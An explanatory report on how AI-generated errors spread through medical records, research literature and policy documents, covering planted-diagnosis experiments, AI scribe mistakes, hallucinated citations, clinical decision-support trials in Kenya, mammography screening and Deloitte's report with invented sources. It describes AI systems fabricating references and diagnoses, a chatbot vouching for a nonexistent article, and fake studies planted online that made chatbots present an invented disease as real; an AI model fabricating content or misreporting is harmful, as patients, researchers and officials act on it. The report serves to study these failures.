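Liu and colleagues tested what happens when an LLM reads a record that already contains AI-written text. They used 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of real critical-care records. LLMs read the notes from each admission and wrote the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay.

In the first experiment, researchers had an LLM summarise the notes so far and inserted the summaries until they made up between 5% and 50% of the record. Other versions of the record contained the same amount of copied human text or boilerplate. The AI summaries made the hospital courses slightly worse, while the copied text and boilerplate had little effect. An AI judge rated the hospital courses 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, when half of the record was AI summaries than when half was copied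 human text. For all seven LLMs tested, the wording also moved further from the clinician's own version.

The content of the summaries mattered more than their style, since having an LLM reword copied human notes made almost no difference. With AI summaries in the record, the LLMs wrote longer hospital courses that included more claims the clinician's version lacked. The share of claims that contradicted the clinician's version barely changed, so many of the added claims may have been true, and the summaries seem to have made the LLMs less selective rather than less accurate.

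In the second experiment, the researchers chose a diagnosis that they could not find in the patient's record and had an LLM add it to an existing note as an unresolved possibility. For the control, the LLM reworded the same passage without adding the diagnosis. They counted a planted diagnosis as repeated if it appeared in the hospital course written from the altered record but not in the one written from the control.

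The main model, Google's Gemma 4 26B, repeated 24.6% of the planted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The models almost always repeated the diagnosis as a possibility, and stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. Overall quality scores hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would have missed the false diagnoses.

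The researchers told the models to write only what the notes supported and to keep any expression of doubt. A model that repeated a planted diagnosis was arguably following these instructions, since the diagnosis was in a note. That may be why the two models with the highest accuracy ratings also repeated planted diagnoses most often. A tool without such instructions might drop the word "possible" more often than these models did.

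A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of hospital courses without knowing which came from the altered records. The clinician judged only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses unsupported and most of the others reasonable for the patient. The main model had repeated seven of the 14, and the clinician rated five of those seven as likely to prompt needless tests or change the patient's care. These ratings are one person's judgment of potential harm, and with only seven cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

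The records predate LLMs, so all the AI text was synthetic. About 95% of the planted diagnoses used the formal title from a coding system, which is not how doctors usually write. The experiment measures how often models repeat an unsupported diagnosis, but not how often AI tools add one to real notes. Liu and colleagues used only open-weight models that they could run themselves, and larger commercial models may behave differently.

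The experiment covered a single round of reading and writing, but a false diagnosis stays in a real record, and every new summary may repeat it. If each of five summaries had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating it, at least one would do so 76% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because a model that leaves out the diagnosis once will probably leave it out again, or higher, because each repetition adds another mention that later summaries may pick up.

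### Two patients with false entries

*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog, found such errors. Two cases show in more detail what happens after a false entry reaches a record.

Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, had surgery for kidney stones in March 2026 and later read her urologist's letter to her family doctor. According to the letter, she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. Cockburn (2026) reported the case for Australia's ABC in *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated*. The error was dangerous partly because a later doctor might have accepted this explanation for the bleeding and stopped looking for the real cause.

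Green was also receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a mention of illegal drugs would affect her case. Gefen (2026) reports in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* that the urologist apologised and corrected the letter after she complained. The urologist thought the error came from dictation or transcription but couldn't determine exactly how. The AI scribe is the likely source, because Green had agreed to its use at her first appointment, but nobody has proved it. A saved recording or transcript would probably have settled the question.

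In a London case, a reviewer caught an AI error but failed to remove it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a summary by Annie, an AI tool that processes incoming documents for doctors' practices. The summary wrongly listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease for a healthy man in his twenties who had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. It also placed the hospital, "Health Hospital", in "Health City". A member of staff started to correct the summary but was distracted and saved the original version.

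The man then received an invitation to diabetic eye screening. The next day, a nurse doing a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis, and together they traced it to the AI summary. Anyone who read the whole summary, with its absurd address, would have seen that something was wrong, but whoever or whatever sent the invitation presumably used only the diabetes diagnosis.

Green found the false claim by reading the letter herself. The London patient had assumed the invitation was an administrative error, and the false diagnosis was discovered only because the nurse questioned it. Cases like these can't show how many false entries remain in the records of patients who never read their letters, or who wouldn't recognise a mistake if they did.

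### Counting invented references

The research literature is also a shared record, and its references are easier to audit than clinical notes because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. LLMs often build false references from real parts, such as an author who works on the subject and a journal that covers it. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older model, wrote six literature reviews, and nearly 20% of the 176 references were fabricated. Fabricated references can enter a paper when a researcher accepts an LLM's suggestions without looking them up, and some have reached government reports.

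In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in papers from three preprint sites and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They looked for titles that matched no known work, then subtracted the share that had been unmatched before LLMs were widely used. They estimated that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, projecting the last months from data up to August. The invented references were spread thinly across many papers, so removing a few fraudulent papers would not solve the problem.

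A study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues found far fewer fabricated references, identifying 4,046 in 2,810 PubMed Central papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* gives the rate at the end of 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

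Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in the same archive were invented in August 2025. With about 51 references per paper, that is nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, or 27 times the Lancet rate. Both teams searched for missing titles, so much of the difference probably comes from how they treated references that were hard to match. The higher estimate also includes the effect of anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022. The true number is therefore very uncertain, but both teams found a steep rise from mid-2024.

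Naddaf and Quill report another estimate, from *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software. The software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by risk, and the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference seemed not to exist. If 65 in every 4,000 or so is typical of all scholarly publishing, more than 110,000 publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference. This estimate doesn't count any false references in the papers the journalists didn't check.

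Detectors can also greatly exaggerate the number of fabricated references. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the rate of fabricated references in surveys of AI research at 17%. A second audit, using reference lists from the source files of 50 surveys, found a rate of about 0.14%. The original figure came almost entirely from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references.

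### Checks that let references through

Zhao and colleagues estimate that moderators at arXiv, a large preprint site, let through 78.8% of invented references. The moderators' job does not include checking every reference, but the papers they rejected contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate of the papers they accepted. Zhao and colleagues also traced biology preprints to their published versions in journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

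The 85.3% figure overstates how often journals miss such references, because it leaves out the papers they rejected. Some editors now check for fake references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told *Nature* that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of them.

### An article that nobody wrote

Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, found that other scholars were citing an article he never wrote. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* gives the article's title as "Education Governance and Datafication" and names Nelli Piattoeva as its supposed co-author. Williamson and Piattoeva have written together on related subjects, which makes the reference plausible.

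A nonexistent article had 43 citations in Google Scholar, according to the librarian Tay in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. When Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it may create a placeholder entry with the title and a citation count. A researcher who searches for the title finds the placeholder, takes it for a real paper and cites it, which raises the count. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article. The chatbot replied that the article existed and pointed to a page from another journal that had cited it.

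Some papers that cite the article are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a person may have made the original mistake. Tay cautions that these papers are poor quality and their dates may be wrong. But references to non-existent papers did spread before chatbots. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) describes a made-up article on scientific writing that had almost 400 citations. AI can produce such references faster, and can mistake earlier citations for proof that a paper exists.

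LLMs might also learn invented references from the published papers they are trained on, and then repeat them. Zhao and colleagues warn of this loop, but Tay considers it unlikely that a particular false reference would appear often enough in the training data to be learned. Neither tested this. Tay did show in a test that a chatbot can accept a false reference through web search alone, so false references can keep circulating even if LLMs don't learn them in training.

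In a 2024 experiment, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg posted two fake studies of "bixonimania", an invented skin condition. Within weeks, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing it as real, Futurism reports. A peer-reviewed paper in *Cureus* later cited one of the fake studies. The journal retracted that paper on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it, according to Pacheco-Torgal (2026).

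### Breaking the loop

An AI summary of earlier notes should contain only information from those notes, so a model that can read the notes gains little from also reading the summary. Liu and colleagues' first experiment suggests that the model writes better without the summary. To skip it, however, the software must identify which passages an AI system wrote, which requires a label that stays attached when the text is copied.

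An "AI-written" label alone would appear on a lot of correct text, and clinicians might soon ignore it. Bahamonde (2026), in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, more usefully distinguishes between what a doctor observed, inferred and verified. If a planted diagnosis were labelled "inferred, not tested", the next doctor would at least know to look for evidence before ordering treatment.

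Links to the original note or recording help readers find that evidence, but a link to an earlier AI summary may lead back to the same mistake. In the London case, a link from the diabetes entry to the hospital's letter would presumably have shown a doctor that the man had tonsillitis.

Research tools can prevent invented references by not letting the LLM write references at all. In a method Tay describes, each passage in a database has an identifier, and the LLM cites only that identifier. An ordinary program checks that the identifier belongs to a passage the search returned, then replaces it with the full reference from the database. The LLM can still cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't make, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common than inventing a reference and harder to detect. Search services can also avoid creating placeholder records for papers they can't find.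 OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to avoid this already.

Corrections are harder, because they have to reach every copy. Correcting the family doctor's note in the knee example leaves the wrong knee on the X-ray request and the surgical referral. When a journal corrects a false reference, it may remain in Google Scholar and in other papers that have copied it. To correct every copy, a hospital has to record where each entry went and notify the recipients. That takes staff time, so it makes sense to start with diagnoses, allergies and medication, where a false entry is most likely to change someone's treatment.

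## From AI advice to patient outcomes

A false diagnosis in a record or a bad suggestion on a screen harms a patient only if someone acts on it and nothing reverses the action in time. Some of the most detailed evidence on how often this happens comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Since early 2024, the officers have been able to get advice from AI Consult, which sends the patient's notes, without identifying details, to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

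### Potentially harmful advice in 1,469 consultations

In the first version of AI Consult, the officer pressed a button to request advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. The physicians read the notes the officer had written before getting the advice, the advice, and the final notes.

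They found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 responses. For example, GPT-4o expanded "FGC" (fair general condition) to "female genital circumcision" and flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude. Potentially harmful advice was more common, appearing in 115 responses. The most common problems were an unsuitable drug (54 responses) and omitting an important possible diagnosis (37).

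| | Consultations | Share of 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks in the AI advice** | | |
| Potentially harmful advice | 115 | 7.8% |
| Fully reflected in the final notes | 25 | 1.7% |
| Partly reflected in the final notes | 42 | 2.9% |
| Adverse outcome found on follow-up | 0 | 0% |
| **Risks in the officer's notes before the advice** | | |
| Safety concern | 547 | 37.2% |
| Fully mitigated after the advice | 67 | 4.6% |
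| Partly mitigated after the advice | 51 | 3.5% |

The officers acted at least partly on 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations, so their miss rate was 58% and the escape rate was 4.6%. Penda's quality team examined follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient whom the advice had injured.

That is reassuring, but 67 patients are too few to show that such advice is harmless. Even if the team would have recognised every injury, the true injury rate could be as high as about 4% of the cases in which harmful advice reached the notes, or two in every 1,000 consultations. The team was also checking its own employer's tool, and it could have missed patients who got worse and went to another clinic.

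### Risks that the advice removed

The physicians had a safety concern about 547 of the officers' notes as they stood before the AI advice. They thought 137 of these notes posed a risk of severe or life-threatening harm. The paper's abstract says that the risk was "fully mitigated" in 118 consultations, but the detailed results show that 67 were fully mitigated and 51 only partly. (It is a coincidence that 67 is also the number of harmful recommendations that reached the notes.)

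More consultations therefore lost a risk after the advice (118) than gained one from it (67). This comparison treats all risks as equal, and there was no group of similar patients whose officers worked without AI. Officers also chose when to use the tool. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that they often skipped it when a case looked familiar, so the sample may contain a larger share of difficult cases than usual.

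Agweyu and colleagues also worried that officers adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The 22% is 118 of all 547 notes with a safety concern, including some where the AI gave no useful warning. Among only the cases with helpful guidance, officers adopted it in 118 and kept a risky plan in 362, which raises the figure to about 25%, still less than half of 58%.

Much of this gap could reflect inertia rather than a preference for bad advice. Officers made no AI-related change to their notes in 62% of consultations. When the researchers re-examined the harmful advice rated as a major concern, they found that most of it involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer who changed nothing would appear to have adopted that advice, but would have ignored a helpful warning. If inertia does explain much of the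 gap, some of the 67 patients would have had the same risky plan without AI.

### A randomised trial in the same clinics

Only a comparison group can show whether patients do better or worse with AI. Penda had redesigned AI Consult to check the notes automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without this version, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

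The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Physicians decided whether each patient's treatment had failed, without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). Before adjustment, the odds of failure were slightly higher with AI (odds ratio about 1.08). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant.

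The paper doesn't explain the reversal, but the likeliest reason is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most patients were in the AI group, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw comparison makes AI look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

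| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

AI lowers the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic, yet the combined rate is higher with AI because most of the patients whose care involved AI went to the clinic where failure is common. Adjusting for the clinic corrects this by comparing patients with and without AI at the same clinic.

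The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide. The trial's estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation, but these estimates are not independent because the statistical model pulls each one towards the average. The result also deserves more caution because it changed direction after adjustment. In absolute terms, the trial is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

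### Why the trial could not detect rare injuries

The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Serious injuries are much rarer than treatment failures. Across both groups, they recorded 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. The researchers afterwards added an exploratory comparison, in which 14 of the analysed patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group had been hospitalised or died. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the odds of hospitalisation or death.

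If AI advice seriously injured one patient in 5,000, the trial's AI group of 4,693 patients would have about one such injury on average, with a 39% chance of none. A single injury would be hard to distinguish from the hospitalisations that happen anyway. But Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, and at that rate 80 patients would be seriously injured annually.

By reviewing individual cases, a reviewer can sometimes trace an injury to one piece of AI advice. This works best when the AI recommends something plainly dangerous, and less well when it fails to mention a diagnosis that the officer also missed, since nobody can be sure that a warning would have changed anything. Comparing rates of rare events directly might require more than 100,000 patients, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The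 researchers considered extending the trial but decided against it, partly because of the cost.

### Better notes without a clear gain in health

The trial did find a difference in the notes. Physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations. The odds that they rated the diagnosis as appropriate were 74% higher in the AI group, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. Some of the difference may reflect better writing rather than better care, because officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes.

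An earlier study at 15 of the clinics found a similar pattern. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits in early 2025. Physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI. In the main seven weeks of the study, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors.

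OpenAI, whose model powers AI Consult, paid for the study and chose the physicians who rated the notes, and several of its employees were co-authors. The raters were blinded, which limits how much this could have influenced individual ratings. But the AI group's notes were also longer, and raters who saw only the notes couldn't tell whether an officer had forgotten to ask a question or had forgotten to write down the answer. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair.

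The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% of visits with it. But when Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, only 4.3% of those treated without AI and 3.8% of those treated with it said they were not feeling better. That difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the questions, and those who didn't may have fared worse. Even so, most of the treatment errors probably did no harm that the patient noticed.

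Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out that many people who visit a primary care clinic have an illness that would clear up without treatment. Prescribing an antibiotic for a cold is an error, but the patient still recovers and may credit the drug. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received unsuitable drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who received only suitable ones (12.3%). Patients' reports can therefore miss errors, especially those that harm other people, for example by increasing antibiotic resistance.

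Clinicians also have to act on good advice for it to prevent injuries. In the trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert. They considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and 42 unsafe to any degree. The officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the physicians thought the officers' response was unjustified in 716.

Korom and colleagues judged that acting on the software's alerts might have prevented two deaths in the earlier study. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, seen by an officer in the group without AI. The software was running in the background and produced several red alerts, but the officer could not see them. The other was an infant in the AI group with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The software recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts did not yet appear reliably on officers' screens, and nobody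 knows whether the officer saw them.

They also report that AI advice did not actively cause harm in any of the 12 safety reports that staff filed during the study. But in three of them, the AI failed to suggest a safer course. One patient received a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, and another had a positive test for a stomach infection that the officer overlooked. The officers might have made the same mistakes without AI, so these cases don't show that it made anyone worse off. Still, counting only harmful recommendations leaves out injuries that a better tool could have prevented.

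### Correct diagnoses after unsafe steps

A clinic visit often involves one main decision, but hospital care involves a series of them. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang et al., November 2026) tested how AI systems handle such a series by replaying the records of 96 patients from a heart ward in China. At each step, an AI system received only the evidence available by then and had to recommend tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. Physicians and other annotators with clinical backgrounds rated a sample of these recommendations for potential harm.

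Of the replays that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm (95% confidence interval 43% to 67%). The figure was 76.2% for a set of US hospital records and 39.6% for a set of teaching cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced model in the test, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those successes included a potentially harmful decision. The most common failure was omitting an urgent action.

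These decisions were simulated, no clinician saw them, and the patients had already received their real care. The US sample also excluded anyone who had died or needed intensive care. Chen and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of patient harm.

The figures are so high partly because each replay gave the AI several chances to fail. About a quarter of the decisions in the Chinese cases were potentially harmful, and a typical replay had about four decisions before the last one. If the errors were independent, about 70% of replays would include at least one. The observed share was 55.2%, which suggests that errors tended to cluster in the same replays. The ratings are also debatable, because ten annotators who rated the same 50 errors agreed little better than chance on which ones could cause moderate or severe harm.

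Chen and colleagues then studied how an AI system responds to correction. They took 150 replays, stopped each at its first serious error and let the system continue after different kinds of feedback. Telling it only that its decision had been rejected fixed 24.8% of the errors. Explaining what was wrong, what to do instead and why fixed 73.6%. A reviewer who can reject outputs but not explain the problem is therefore a weak check on a system that goes on making decisions.

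However, new and unrelated risks appeared within the next two steps in 30.2% of the cases that received a specific correction. New risks also followed 19.7% of the bare rejections, so the corrections did not cause all of them. Giving a specific correction instead of a bare rejection raised the rate of new risks by an estimated 10.5 percentage points, though the increase could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 points.

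The corrections were seldom wrong, but Chen and colleagues suggest that the AI systems sometimes kept following them after new test results made them outdated. Suppose a doctor tells an AI system to continue a blood thinner because the patient may have a clot. If a scan the next day rules out the clot, the system needs to reconsider the drug. A doctor who corrects an AI plan should therefore check the revised plan when new results arrive, as they would after correcting a junior colleague's plan.

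### More cancers found in breast screening

AI has clearer benefits in breast screening, where the question is much narrower. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women that compared AI-supported screening with the standard practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. The software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*), so no woman's result depended on software alone.

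Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, according to Sánchez. It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared, so AI did not cause more false alarms.

Finding more cancers would not be enough if the software also led radiologists to miss dangerous ones. The experiment with NHS readers suggested it might, because they missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them. The Swedish researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, which just met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20%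 or more.

AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without AI. But these percentages count a cancer as missed only if it was diagnosed during the two-year follow-up (an interval cancer). The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women and only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms during that time. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, making treatment unnecessary. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

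The trial nevertheless goes further than most studies of AI in medicine, because it checked the AI-supported readings against cancers that appeared later. Screening makes this possible because every woman gets the same examination, further tests settle most suspicious findings, and cancer registries or later visits reveal many of the missed cancers. By contrast, a clinical officer who treats a cough may never learn whether the diagnosis was right.

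### What stops an error before injury

Some errors do little damage because a clinician can reverse them. A false alarm in breast screening leads to more tests, and sometimes a biopsy, before anyone starts treatment. The woman has an anxious wait, but her health usually doesn't suffer. Stopping a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy may not undo the harm it has already done. Whether an error can be reversed also depends on how quickly someone corrects it, as with the infant who needed oxygen immediately.

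Later evidence can expose an error that nobody noticed at the time. If an officer accepts an AI suggestion that a child's fever is viral, and the child still has it three days later, the next clinician has a reason to reconsider the diagnosis. In the stomach infection case, though, the positive result was already available, and both the officer and the AI missed it.

Follow-up makes it more likely that such evidence reaches a clinician. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, and some of the sicker ones after a day. During the trial, these calls may have prompted a few patients in both groups to return sooner, so the same AI advice could injure more people at a clinic that doesn't make such calls.

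In the Chinese cases, 29% of the decisions at the last step before discharge were potentially harmful, compared with 23% at admission. This is a bad time for errors to increase, because the hospital has fewer opportunities for follow-up once nurses and doctors stop seeing the patient every day.

A second professional can stop an error if they look at the patient or the evidence for themselves. The second radiologist does this for high-risk mammograms, and so did the London nurse who questioned a false diabetes diagnosis. Many clinical officers in Kenya have no senior colleague to ask. AI Consult can catch some of an officer's mistakes, but it can't independently check its own advice.

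These safeguards can matter more than the AI's error rate. Suppose potentially harmful advice reaches the notes in 46 of every 1,000 consultations, as it did in the safety study, and 70% of those patients would recover anyway. That leaves about 14 at risk of injury. If follow-up catches nine in ten of these errors in time, one or two patients are injured. Without follow-up, all 14 are injured. Before adopting AI Consult because Penda's patients came to no apparent harm, a clinic should therefore find out whether it can follow up its own patients as closely.

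## Fabricated evidence in policy documents

Nothing visibly goes wrong when a government report cites an invented source, so someone has to look the source up to find the error. A patient who got the wrong treatment, by contrast, may come back still ill, which gives the next clinician a reason to look again. In the best-documented case of invented sources, the consulting firm Deloitte and an Australian government department both reviewed the report before its release, and a university researcher noticed the invented sources afterwards.

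### AI in Deloitte's welfare review

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated system that penalises unemployed people who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check whether the system worked as the law and government policy required. The review cost about A$440,000 (US$290,000) and produced a 237-page final report dated 4 July 2025 (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

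Deloitte later described its use of AI in a letter that the Department of Finance released. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could analyse the system's computer code with a tool based on ChatGPT. Shortly before issuing its documents, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a prepared summary of a court case and to complete and format a source list and draft citations. The tools were ChatGPT and MyAssist, a Deloitte platform that ran on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

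Even using an LLM to format footnotes can introduce false details. Completing a citation means filling in whatever is missing, and an LLM that doesn't have the right title or page number may make up a plausible one.

Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that six footnotes in the report cited a non-existent book on welfare law attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney. Each gave exact pages, such as 47–9 or 122–5. The report also cited a second non-existent book attributed to Crawford and a non-existent article attributed to Carolyn Adams. In *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, Tadros and Karp (2025) also identify a citation to a non-existent report attributed to Björn Regnell of Lund University in Sweden.

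Deloitte's summary of the court case was also wrong. In 2019, Deanna Amato won a challenge to a debt raised under Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme for recovering benefit overpayments. Deloitte wrote that the judge had said officials must have evidence for a debt and can't lawfully reduce entitlements on an unsupported assumption. It cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders, but the orders have no such paragraphs. It also misspelt the judge's name and gave the case number of an unrelated migration case.

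Two web addresses in the original footnotes end with a website's name, a plus sign and a number, which looks like text copied from a chatbot's search results. Somebody may have used a chatbot to find sources as well as to format them, or the fragments may have appeared while the AI was completing the citations.

### What each reviewer checked

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had trained the team to compare AI output with the original sources. It said its staff had reviewed the output before using it, correcting some errors but missing others. Six weeks later, its chief executive wrote in an apology (Deloitte, 2025) that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts could be true if somebody read the completed citations but did not look up the works cited.

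The department then had a chance to catch the invented sources. On 1 July, three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting problems, nine about broken links in the footnotes and three about page numbers. The official had evidently clicked through the footnotes, but this could not expose the invented books and articles because they had no links.

The department had already received a citation to the false book in Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the companion document dated 18 June.

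Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors after publication. He read a passage that credited Crawford with a book he had never heard of, outside her field. He told the Associated Press that the book was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". Rudge went on to identify up to 20 errors, according to ETSII UPM's *When AI «hallucinates»* (2025).

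Rudge could spot the invented book more easily because he studied its subject, welfare law, and worked at the same university as Crawford. A reader in another country, or an official trained in economics, would have had little reason to doubt that an Australian law professor had written a book on welfare law.

After a journalist raised the problem, department staff checked the sources one by one. They flagged about a third of the final report's roughly 140 entries. Many had minor errors, such as a wrong year or an outdated link. But about 20 entries, some of them repeats, cited works that staff could not find or concluded did not exist.

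A failed search doesn't prove that a source is invented. The same staff had trouble finding a 2025 Act of Parliament when checking the final report, although they had found it when checking the companion document. Even so, the exercise shows that the missing check would have taken little time. At five minutes per entry, one person could have looked up all 140 in less than 12 hours.

### Why sources go unchecked

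Officials reviewing a report about a system they run mostly want to know whether its findings are fair and its recommendations workable, and they can judge both without opening the sources. The department's comments of 1 July were about the report's presentation, and checking presentation would not reveal a false reference in the correct format.

A precise citation also suggests that someone has checked the source. Before LLMs, this was a fair assumption, because inventing a book with a plausible publisher and page range took some effort and writers usually had no reason to do it. An LLM can invent these details with no extra effort, so a page number is now much weaker evidence that somebody has read the page.

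Clients also pay consultants partly to avoid doing the checking themselves. Tadros and Karp report that Deloitte had won contracts worth almost A$25 million from the department since 2021. In a later letter, a deputy secretary wrote that the department had expected "the highest level of quality assurance". But on the second page of the revised report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), Deloitte states that it had not tried to independently verify the academic and other outside literature, unless it noted otherwise.

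The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations might have checked the citations more closely if it had known how Deloitte produced them. It had assessed and approved the AI analysis of the code, but Deloitte had not told it about using AI for the two publishing tasks. Deloitte later acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use, according to letters the department released.

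A client department could ask its contractor for a copy of every page cited in a report. The contractor couldn't supply pages from a book that doesn't exist. To catch real sources that the report misrepresents, someone at the department would also have to read the pages, but they could limit this to the few most important sources.

### Corrections, disclosure and refund

The department heard about the errors from a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review* on 22 August, and asked Deloitte for an explanation the same day. Deloitte drafted a statement to the press saying that a few titles "did not fully match the corresponding sources". This understated the problem, because the books did not exist. Deloitte sent the draft to the department for approval, but an official replied that she couldn't approve a statement based on Deloitte's own assurances.

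That evening, before it had found all the errors, Deloitte wrote that they were limited to the footnotes and reference list and did not affect the report's substance. Five days later, the journalist asked about the invented quotation, which was in the main text.

On 2 September, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed the employment department of the "nature and cause of the errors". The employment department objected that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never said that AI was the cause. It demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract's value. The department confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had paid. Australian Greens senator Barbara Pocock had called for a full refund.

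The department published a corrected report on 3 October, three months after the date on the original. Deloitte had removed or replaced the false references and rewritten the summary of the court case. It had also added a disclosure that it used GPT-4o, but only for the approved code analysis. The report's note on the corrections did not mention AI. Anyone who read only the corrected report could reasonably, but wrongly, have connected the false references with the code analysis.

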